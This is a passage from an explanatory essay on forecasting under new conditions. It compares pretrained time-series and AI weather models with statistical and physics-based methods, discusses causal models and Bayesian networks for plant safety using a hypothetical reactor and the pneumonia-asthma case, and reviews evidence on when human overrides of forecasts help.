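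Rob Hyndman, a statistician who writes widely used forecasting software, considers weak comparisons an even bigger problem than leakage. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026), he says developers often compare pretrained models with badly tuned statistical methods, or leave out the combinations of methods that win forecasting competitions. He accepts that these models make large-scale forecasting easier, but holds that nobody has yet demonstrated a general gain in accuracy. He advises organisations to test models on their own data by forecasting from successive points in the past. He wrote this six days before Google released TimesFM-3.

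### Tests on data that no model could have seen

Ebrahim and colleagues included strong combinations of statistical methods in their comparison and took several steps to avoid data leakage. On 7,200 artificial series, TimesFM-3 was rarely the best method, but its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario. Every conventional method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. The conventional methods failed worst when a monthly series covered only two years. With at least four years of data and a seasonal pattern of the kind ARIMA assumes, ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3. ARIMA also had a better worst case than TimesFM-3 for forecasts 25 to 48 months ahead.

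The next test used 101 monthly series on the US economy from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. ARIMA had an average scaled error of 0.540 and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 1,000 series from the M4 competition, which could have leaked into its training data, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the methods that finished fifth to seventh in 2018.

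The cleanest test for electricity began in October 2026. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a system that runs every model at 11:30 each morning, half an hour before the European day-ahead market closes. All the models receive the same data and forecast the next day's price, load, and wind and solar output in six market zones. The system stores the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the outcomes cannot leak into the forecasts.

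Over the first 32 days, access to weather forecasts reduced the errors of ten pretrained models by 37 to 51 percent. With the forecasts, they matched or beat boosted trees that the researchers had trained for the task. Model size, which ranged from 3 million to 331 million parameters, mattered much less. The grid operators' forecasts were still better for wind and solar, where the best single pretrained models had 16 to 22 percent more error. For load, the gap was 4 to 6 percent, too small to be sure of after 32 days. The test period was also in autumn, so it included neither a winter peak nor a summer heatwave.

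Neural networks trained on local data can be somewhat more accurate than established methods. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had 6.6 to 10.7 percent less error than those methods. For a grid with a typical error of 600 MW, that would cut the error by about 40 to 64 MW. The pretrained Chronos-2 was competitive on local feeders and individual customers without local training, but it failed to capture special events in the load of a whole German control area. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports errors of 7.7 to over 14 percent for solar, wind and load from pretrained models used without adaptation, and describes these errors as far too high for grid operations.

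A readable model can be about as accurate as a complex one in this field too, as the additive model for MISO's grid was when compared with boosted trees. For ordinary days, a grid operator has to weigh a complex model's reduction of perhaps a tenth in average error against how easily staff can correct the forecast. Average error indicates little about how a model will perform on the rare days when that correction matters most.

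### AI weather models and broken records

Weather is the best-tested case of forecasting unprecedented conditions, because some place on Earth breaks a weather record every day. Weather services have long used physics-based models. AI weather models are neural networks trained instead on decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a dataset that reconstructs the global atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model.

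Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out the first global assessment of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang's team tested three AI models against HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models performed well overall, but they underestimated how often weather would break records and by how much. Their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural weakness in unprecedented conditions.

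Two studies in October 2026 disputed this, arguing that the comparison was unfair because the three AI models produced a different kind of forecast from HRES.

### Why a good average forecast misses records

Developers had trained the AI models to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 42 °C with probability 0.2 and 36 °C otherwise, and the local record is 40 °C. The average is

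$$0.8\times 36+0.2\times 42=37.2.$$

A model that forecasts 37.2 °C on every such day will never predict a record, even though one in five of these days sets one. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome. If that outcome behaves like a random draw, the model will predict a record 42 °C on a fifth of these days. Its mean squared error will be 11.5, twice the 5.8 of the average forecast, but it will correctly predict a fifth of the records.

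Choosing the test cases afterwards adds a second problem. Suppose the average forecast is 38 °C and outcomes follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C. On days that turn out hotter than a threshold $u$, the forecast is too low by an average of

$$E[Y-38\mid Y>u]=2\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{u-38}{2},$$

where $Y$ is the temperature that occurs, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For days above 40 °C the shortfall is 3.1 degrees, and for days above 42 °C it is 4.7 degrees. The forecast is a perfect estimate of the average, yet it appears to get worse as the records get more extreme. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore arise even if the AI models had no trouble with new conditions.

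A fairer test scores probability forecasts on every day, including days without a record. The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if one occurs and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. In the first example, a forecaster who always gives a 20 percent chance scores 0.16. One who always gives a 100 percent chance scores 0.80, but would score a perfect 0 if the test included only the days with records.

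### Heat records in ensemble forecasts

Weather services obtain such probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability is 20 percent. Newer AI models produce ensembles too. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

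| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead (percent) | Records hotter than every member (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45 |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14 | 9–16 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24 | 9–17 |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts made from 12 hours to five days ahead. On 19 July 2022, London's midday temperature was higher than any of the 50 members of the physics-based ensemble predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

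The statistical correction in the second row is a very simple model. It replaces the ensemble with a bell curve that has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mu=a+b\,m+\text{seasonal terms},\qquad \sigma^2=\gamma+\delta s^2$$

Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the ensemble's own mean and variance. The seasonal terms have two coefficients, so the correction needs only six fitted numbers for each place and lead time. With this correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models.

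The corrected forecasts achieved this partly by predicting too many records. Three days ahead, 72 records occurred for every 100 they implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected ensemble, which predicted too few. The AI models therefore kept a real advantage, but much of the gap in missed records came from a fault that a small, readable model could correct.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the physics-based one, also in 2022, with records based on 1979 to 2021. They used a score that combines the chance of a record with its size. Two days ahead, the AI models' scores were 18 to 34 percent better for heat records and 34 to 41 percent better for cold records. Ten days ahead, their advantage for heat records fell to between 2 and 10 percent.

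They then raised the threshold to the old record plus twice the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly highs. The AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to between 55 and 62 percent. However, only 28 cases of heat passed this threshold, some of them probably from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had also predicted such extremes about eight times too often, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble by a standard measure of the whole forecast. An emergency planner who worries mainly about missed heatwaves would therefore gain much less from the AI models than the overall score suggests.

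### How firm are the weather results?

Whether AI or physics-based models predict record-breaking weather better depends partly on which dataset researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. In 2022, the ECMWF data contained 795,818 record-breaking values and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the ECMWF data, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for heat. AI models seem to do best when tested against data that resemble their training data.

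Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent test. Three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores for heat records were 7 to 10 percent better than the physics-based ensemble's. At three and a half days, when most of the forecasts were for daytime, they were 16 to 19 percent better. Both kinds of ensemble missed more records at the stations, where 50 to 52 percent of records were hotter than every AI member forecast, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell many kilometres wide can easily miss a local peak.

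For wind, the results are mixed. Three of the four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble for winds at the old record, but the fourth, a reduced version of a larger model, was 29 percent worse than the ensemble two days ahead. For winds far beyond the record, two more models were about 5 percent worse ten days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the earlier kind of test, with single forecasts for 2020. The ranking of HRES and the AI models for temperature depended on the reference data, but HRES predicted the strength of wind records more accurately whichever reference they used, so Zhang and colleagues' concern remains.

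Both new studies cover a single year of ensemble forecasts. Their records also include unusually warm winter nights, which are rarely dangerous. Neither study tested forecasts of tropical cyclones or extreme rain, and neither measured whether the forecasts would have led to better decisions. Within those limits, they are good evidence that a complex data-driven model can outperform a physics-based one in conditions a place has not experienced before, at least for temperature.

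### From the atmosphere to a chemical plant

The physics-based model that AI models compete with is itself highly complex, so their success is not an argument against simple models. The physics-based model needs a supercomputer, while an AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

AI weather models also have far more data to learn from than a chemical plant could provide. They train on about four decades of weather from the whole planet, so a temperature that would break the record in London may be common in the data from Madrid. They start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physics-based system computes from observations. A chemical plant may have only a few years of data from one reactor. Its owner could pool data with similar plants or simulate accidents missing from its data, but a model trained on simulations would inherit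 their errors.

The hypothetical vessel described earlier, which runs at 150 °C and trips at 180 °C, shows what can go wrong. Suppose its reaction gives off 100 kilowatts of heat at 150 °C, and the heat doubles with every 10-degree rise. The plant's records cover only 145 to 155 °C, where the heat ranges from 71 to 141 kilowatts. Engineers could fit at least three models to those records.

| Model | Heat at 150 °C (kW) | Heat at 180 °C (kW) |
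|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 106 | 318 |
| Boosted trees | about 100 | about 141 |
| Doubling rule | 100 | 800 |

The models are almost equally accurate within the range of the records. Outside that range, the boosted trees can't predict much above the highest value in their training data, a weakness that Jerome and Simon also noted on series with a trend. The straight line is as easy to read as the doubling rule, but at 180 °C it predicts less than half the heat. An operator who relied on it would expect much more time than they really had.

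The doubling rule does better because it reflects how the reaction behaves, but it helps only if the reaction still behaves that way at 180 °C. A second reaction could start at 170 °C, for example, and release even more heat. Engineers can check for this by heating a small sample in a laboratory, without waiting for data from the plant.

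## When does a decision need a causal model?

Knowledge of how a process works, such as the doubling rule for the reactor's heat, matters even more when someone is about to act, because the action can change the outcome the model forecasts. Scheduling another generator doesn't change electricity demand, so a grid operator only needs to know what load usually follows a given weather forecast and date. A dam operator who opens a gate changes the river level downstream, and so needs a model of how the gate affects that level.

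### Predicting after an observation and after an action

Statisticians write the grid operator's prediction as $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of outcome $y$ in cases where $x$ occurred. The dam operator needs $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ if someone sets $x$, regardless of what normally determines it. The two probabilities can differ widely when people's past actions have shaped the records.

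Suppose a chemical plant has records of 1,000 episodes of high temperature.

| Operators' response | Episodes | Incidents | Incident rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added coolant | 990 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Did not add coolant | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All episodes | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6 |

At moderate temperatures, where operators rarely add coolant, the incident rate is 1 percent. A model trained only on temperatures and incidents will therefore predict a lower risk for a hot reactor than for a warm one. This forecast is correct as long as operators keep adding coolant. But if the plant uses the model to decide which episodes need attention, operators may stop adding coolant to hot reactors. At an incident rate of 50 percent, 1,000 untreated episodes would lead to about 500 incidents instead of six.

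The 50 percent figure is an estimate of $P(\text{incident} \mid \text{hot}, do(\text{no coolant}))$ only if the ten untreated episodes were otherwise similar to the rest. Even then, ten episodes are so few that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent.

The assumption of similarity can fail badly. Suppose ten of the 1,000 episodes happened during power cuts, which stop the reactor's stirrer. In five of these the coolant pump stopped too, and all five ended in an incident. In the other five a backup pump delivered coolant, and one ended in an incident. With the power on, operators treated 985 episodes and left five alone, and nothing went wrong in any of them. The totals match the table exactly, but most of the danger now comes from the power cuts. To estimate the effect of withholding coolant, an engineer takes the incident rate in each group $z$ and weights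 it by how common the group is:

$$P(y \mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)=1.00\times 0.01+0\times 0.99=0.01$$

In that case, 1 percent of hot episodes would lead to an incident if operators never added coolant, compared with 0.2 percent if they always did. Coolant still helps, but far less than it appears to from the table.

The formula works only if $z$ includes everything that affects both the use of coolant and the outcome, and leaves out anything the coolant affects. Adjusting for the temperature ten minutes later, for example, would hide the benefit of coolant, which works by lowering that temperature. The records don't show which variables belong in $z$, so the engineer has to know how the plant works.

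### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Medical researchers met the same problem in the 1990s. They trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network gave a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived in 86 percent of random pairs. The figure for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, was 77 percent.

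A less accurate model made of readable rules revealed the danger, because one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their risk.

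The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they used logistic regression instead. The regression model had the same fault, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Their caution was justified. In a later talk, summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana described finding the same false pattern for chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based model had not included these patterns, and the team recognised them only after fitting a modern additive model. The additive model was also accurate, ranking 85.7 percent of pairs of patients correctly in a test on 4,352 patients, compared with 84.3 percent for logistic regression and 84.6 percent for a random forest,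 which averages many decision trees.

The additive model was readable, but that did not make it causal. Its graph showed that asthma was associated with fewer deaths, and people with medical knowledge had to work out why. An expert can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but can't tell from the data by how much, because most of the patients with asthma had received intensive care. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the error, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. A corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them than the original.

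Whether the pattern is a fault depends on the decision. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under the usual care, but thinks it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, makes a similar distinction in economics. A model that predicts which countries will escape poverty is less valuable to policymakers than one that identifies the causes of development, because they need to know the causes to see what they could do.

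### Do causal relations hold up better when conditions change?

Supporters of causal models often make a further claim, that causal relations stay valid when conditions change. If so, a model built on them should drift less. The reasoning is that if a model includes every direct cause of an outcome, and those causes keep working in the same way, then changes elsewhere cannot break it. In the version that Nastl and Hardt (2024) give in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the causal predictor satisfies

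$$E_{\text{test}}[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))]\le \min_f \sup_{Q} E_Q[\ell(Y,f(X))],$$

where $\ell$ is the error and $Q$ ranges over every situation that interventions on the inputs could create. In words, no other predictor has a better worst case.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an artificial task in which an object's shape determines its label, while its colour only tends to match the label in the training data. When colour matched the label in 98 percent of training cases and the relation was reversed in the test, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14 percent. A model that used only shape stayed near 85 percent.

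Nastl and Hardt looked for the same advantage in real data and did not find it. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, none of them industrial, and tested each model on a population it had not been trained on. They relied on existing research to decide which inputs were causes. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They considered obesity only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can itself add weight.

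In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both familiar and new populations. They also lost no more accuracy than the restricted models when the population changed. Adding effects of the outcome to the list of causes improved forecasts for new populations, and special causal learning methods did no better than standard ones. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that data like these often meet its assumptions. In two of the hospital tasks, their strict lists of causes included only five of 7,491 inputs.

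Several replies have tried to explain the result. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks where causal models had lost by the most. Many of the inputs labelled causal had an unstable relation to the outcome, while many of the others were stable. They take this as a sign of wrong labels or unmeasured causes. They also generated artificial data from

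$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf r$ holds the non-causal ones and $s$ is 1 in training. The model with all inputs won when $s$ stayed at 1, and the causal model won when $s$ changed to −1.

Some algebra shows how large the change has to be. If $x$ and $\mathbf r$ are uncorrelated, the noise has variance 1 and $\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r$ has variance $B$, then the mean squared error is $1+(1-s)^2B$ with all inputs and $1+s^2B$ with the causal input alone. The causal model is better only when $s$ is below 0.5, so the other inputs have to lose more than half of their original effect. (The equation would look the same if $\mathbf r$ were a set of causes whose strength had changed, so the experiment is really about stability.)

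In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point to hidden causes as the explanation. For example, household income helps predict who receives food stamps, but a state's economic policies may affect both income and food stamp receipt, and those policies differ between states. If the data leave out such a cause, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome changes from place to place. Other inputs can then improve the forecast by acting as proxies for the missing cause. In a chemical plant, an unmeasured impurity might affect a reaction, and the colour of the raw material might indicate the impurity even though colour has no effect on the reaction.

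In tests on public datasets, boosted trees were right in 69.9 percent of cases from new populations when given only strict causes, 76.7 percent when arguable causes were added, and 77.0 percent with every input. Nearly all of the gain came from the arguable causes, which suggests that the strictness of the list reduced accuracy more than the restriction to causes did.

A forecaster may also have a few observations from the new conditions, as grid operators did soon after the lockdowns began. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied this case for linear regression. Causal knowledge gives the forecaster a shortlist of $k$ candidate models, and the new observations help to pick the best. If the best model's mean squared error is lower than the others' by at least $\Delta$, the number of new observations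 needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\log k}{\Delta},$$

up to a constant. With ten candidates, a gap of 0.1 takes about 23 observations and a gap of 0.01 about 230. Large changes in conditions tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most then. When the candidates differ too little, no method can reliably exploit the shortlist.

Causal knowledge can also guide a model without restricting it to causal inputs. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new inputs by combining existing ones, using an approximate causal diagram as a loose guide. In tests on real data, its models kept 91.4 to 95.2 percent of their performance when the place or year changed. In two of the three tests, inputs that a rival method built from correlations did worse than the raw data. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025),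 researchers trained a model on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on older ones. The version that used only causal inputs was accurate, but a version that also used the other inputs was more accurate.

Discarding inputs because they are not causes usually makes ordinary forecasts less accurate under moderate change. But these studies tested only forecasts, not predictions of what would happen if someone acted. A model with every input could forecast incidents well at a new plant and still wrongly predict the effect of withholding coolant.

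Northcott's *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (2017) defends models that do not represent causes. Before the 2012 US presidential election, several forecasters who combined opinion polls correctly predicted the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a percentage point of Barack Obama's national vote share. The best models based on general factors, such as economic growth, typically miss the governing party's share by two to three points. Northcott accepts that a polling model does not explain the result and is little help with hypothetical cases. Unlike a voter, a campaign manager deciding where to spend money needs a model that can do both.

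### When accidents are too rare to learn from

Another reason for safety engineers to want causal models is that they have so few accidents to study. DNV GL, a quality-assurance and risk-management company, makes this argument in *AI + Safety*, a position paper by Simen Eldevik. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted To Keep the Oil and Gas Industry Safe?*, an article from SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the paper holds that major accidents in the industry are too rare for data-driven models alone to capture. Eldevik considers it essential to combine such models with experts' causal and physics-based knowledge whenever AI informs or makes decisions in safety-critical systems. The paper also proposes using physics to generate data on situations missing from the records.

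If a plant has run for 20 years without a major accident, its record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only accident rates above about 0.15 a year. The record is therefore compatible with both one accident every ten years and one every 10,000 years.

A causal model can break the accident into steps that engineers are able to measure separately. Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, operators miss the alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the accident rate is

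$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\text{ per year.}$$

Engineers can estimate each number from tests, maintenance records and other plants, without waiting for an accident. But the estimate is only as good as the chain of steps. DNV GL sells safety assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, though the argument does not depend on that.

### How engineers build a causal Bayesian network

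A causal Bayesian network is a common way to write down such a model. It consists of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a table of probabilities for each variable. *CausalOps* (Maier, Schlattl and colleagues, 2023), which applies the method to car safety, describes the usual steps. A team chooses the variables, draws the arrows, fills in the probabilities and tests the result, going back to an earlier step when necessary.

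For the hot reactor with power cuts, three variables are enough: power $z$, coolant $x$ and incident $y$. Power affects both coolant and incidents, and coolant affects incidents, so the team draws three arrows. The network then calculates the probability of any combination as

$$P(z,x,y)=P(z)\,P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z,x).$$

To predict the effect of withholding coolant, the engineer deletes the arrow from power to coolant, because the decision now sets $x$. This removes the middle term, and summing over $z$ gives the same 1 percent as before. Without the deletion, the network would give the 50 percent found in the plant's records.

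The team can test the network by checking whether it reproduces the overall incident rate of 0.6 percent. This check is worth doing, but it can't show that the arrows point from cause to effect. For the backup cooling pump described earlier, "heat starts the pump" and "the pump causes heat" can fit the same records equally well. Maier and colleagues point out that such a diagram is not causal by default, and that reading it as causal is a strong assumption.

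The arrows in a causal diagram can come from experts, for instance through structured rounds of interviews, or from algorithms that search the data for variables that become independent once others are known. These algorithms often produce several possible diagrams rather than one. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, established algorithms either failed to run or picked inputs that predicted no better than the researchers' own broader selection.

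A Bayesian network can also grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024, many of them for combinations that nobody has seen. The diagram can't contain loops. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so to model this feedback engineers have to draw the same variables again for each time step.

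### Small diagrams help people more than complete ones

Researchers usually judge a method for finding causal models by how much of the true structure it recovers. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg surveyed 234 papers on such methods and found none that tested whether people could use the output. Kleinberg and Marsh (2021) had earlier found that people given complex causal diagrams decided no better than people given no information, while simple diagrams focused on the particular decision helped.

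Korshakova and colleagues then varied the size of the diagrams. They gave 598 members of the public eight everyday problems, such as how an overworked business owner should manage his time, each with four possible answers and a causal diagram. People chose the best answer 76 percent of the time with two items in the diagram, 73 percent with seven and 70 percent with eleven. In a second experiment, with 797 people, participants again did better with smaller diagrams. They answered correctly 74 percent of the time when the diagram had a feedback loop and 69 percent when it did not, possibly because a loop prompts people to think about the whole system.

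The effect of diagram size is small, and the smallest diagrams nearly gave the answer away. For the business owner, the two items were "delegation" and "effective time management", and the right answer was to hire people and delegate. Extra items made that hint harder to find. In real decisions, someone first has to know which two items matter. Neither of the newer experiments included people without a diagram, and no participant worked on a problem from their own job. Plant operators know their process far better than these participants knew their problems. Researchers have tested a related tool, the influence diagram, on people in a simulated control room.

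Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, raise a similar concern about safety specialists' models. Engineers have moved from fault trees, which trace an accident to chains of component failures, to Bayesian networks and more elaborate models of people and organisations. Ale and Slater argue that the more closely a model resembles the real system, the harder it is to understand, until engineers need a second, simpler model to explain the first. They grant that such a complex model can still be useful, because engineers can run it faster than real time and see a rare failure before it happens.

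They also stress what they call the denominator problem. Companies record failures much more carefully than successes. If the plant with the hot reactor had kept only its six incident reports, five without coolant and one with it, nobody could have calculated the incident rate with or without coolant, because that also requires records of the 994 episodes in which nothing happened.

Ale and Slater's last objection is that organisations often ignore causes they already know. Similar fires had occurred elsewhere before flammable cladding spread the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346, involved a system vulnerable to a single failure. Ale and Slater argue that senior managers in such cases knew the design broke basic engineering principles, so a more sophisticated model would have changed little. These examples were chosen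 after the fact and don't show how many accidents detailed models have prevented.

### What happens when a cause is missing

The main weakness of a causal model is that its predictions can be wrong because it leaves out a significant cause, and the model gives no sign of the omission. Northcott uses the example of a cannonball dropped from a tower. A model that includes only gravity predicts the fall very accurately, and will do so for other towers too, as long as no other significant cause is present.

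The estimate of one accident in 10,000 years could be a hundred times too low if the failures share a cause. Suppose that once a century a power cut disables the cooling, the alarm and the safety instrumented system together. An accident would then happen about once in 100 years, even if all three failure rates were correct. Collecting more data on the pump or the alarm would make those rates more precise but would not correct this error. This is why the safety instrumented system's independence matters so much, and why engineers search specifically for failures with a shared cause.

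A data-driven model can sometimes help engineers find a missing cause. If unexplained incidents cluster on days with a certain supplier's material or a certain electricity meter reading, the model may detect the pattern before anyone knows the reason, and engineers can then investigate. But the model needs examples to learn from, and a plant that has never had a power cut during a hot episode has no examples of that combination.

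## Do people improve forecasts when they override them?

A person who knows about a cause that a model leaves out can correct the forecast before the effect appears in the data. A shop's planner may have heard that the road outside will close, and a river forecaster may know that a dam is about to release water. But people also change forecasts when they have no information beyond what the model already uses. Most of the evidence on how often overrides help comes from commerce, where companies can compare the model's forecast, the planner's forecast and the actual sales for thousands of products.

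### The case against overriding

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case against expert judgment in 1954, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed some 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas on questions such as who would succeed in training, reoffend or recover from a psychiatric illness. In nearly all of them the formula was at least as accurate. By 1996 Meehl and William Grove had collected 136 such studies, and only eight favoured the expert. Meehl and Grove attributed those eight results to chance and to the experts having had more information.

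In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas that gave every input the same weight, instead of weights fitted to data, usually predicted better than experts did. People are good at choosing which facts matter, but they weigh them inconsistently, so the same facts can lead to different predictions on different days.

Meehl accepted that people should override a formula in exceptional cases. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and a colleague learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The colleague should ignore the formula, because the fact is decisive and the formula has no input for it. Researchers call such facts broken-leg cues. However, people tend to mistake other facts for broken-leg cues.

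These studies mostly compare a person's forecasts with a formula's. Someone who overrides a model starts from its forecast, so even a person who forecasts badly alone could improve that forecast by stepping in only when it matters.

### How large an override should be

Even a planner with a genuine broken-leg cue has to judge how much to change the forecast. A change in the right direction reduces the error only if it is less than twice as large as it should be. If a model forecasts sales of 100 and the shop sells 120, any revised forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement, but raising the forecast to 150 increases the error from 20 to 30.

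The same logic applies to averages. Let ε be the model's error (forecast minus outcome) and η the change a person makes. The mean squared error then changes by

$$E[(\varepsilon+\eta)^2]-E[\varepsilon^2]=E[\eta^2]+2E[\varepsilon\eta].$$

The term $E[\eta^2]$ is never negative, so every change adds some noise. The term $2E[\varepsilon\eta]$ is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, and overrides reduce the mean squared error only if this term outweighs the noise. A planner who moves forecasts up or down by five units at random adds 25 to the mean squared error. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele use a version of this formula in the web appendix to a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. They point out that managers can have useful private information and still make forecasts worse.

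### What planners' overrides achieve

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 commercial forecasts from six earlier studies and found that overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Results differed widely between companies. In an earlier version of the analysis, cited by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, the rate of improvement ranged from 16.5 percent in one dataset to 84.4 percent in another.

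Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future demand. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) reports that planners often adjust a forecast because the previous one had a large error. Such an error is often noise, and many models already correct for part of it, as exponential smoothing does through its smoothing parameter α, so a planner who also reacts to it corrects for the same error twice.

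Planners at a major European grocery retailer made a similar mistake, often compensating for weather or a discount that the AI system had already taken into account. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the German logistics university KLU, reports on an analysis by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) of 30 million AI forecasts of daily sales, each for one product in one store. Planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts, and only half of the changes were improvements. But when planners had information the system lacked, such as knowledge of a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement rose to more than 70 percent.

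The success rate of overrides can mislead because it ignores how much each override changes the error. If nine overrides each remove one unit of error and a tenth adds 20 units, the success rate is 90 percent, but the forecasts are worse overall. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, in which larger changes tended to improve accuracy and small ones to reduce it. Large changes are more likely to reflect real news than small ones, which may be little more than tinkering.

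### Why cuts do better than increases

In commercial data, planners usually do better when they lower a forecast than when they raise it. Fildes and colleagues found that cuts typically improved accuracy, especially large cuts, while increases were more likely to reduce it. The grocery planners often made large increases, such as doubling the AI's forecast, and these were often inaccurate. Their cuts were rarer and more accurate.

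*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at deciding whether to raise or lower a forecast and at judging how much to lower it, but bad at judging how much to raise it.

Part of the reason is that sales cannot fall below zero, so a planner can cut a forecast of 100 units by at most 100 but can raise it by any amount. If demand falls to 50, even a cut to zero leaves an error of 50 units, the same as the model's.

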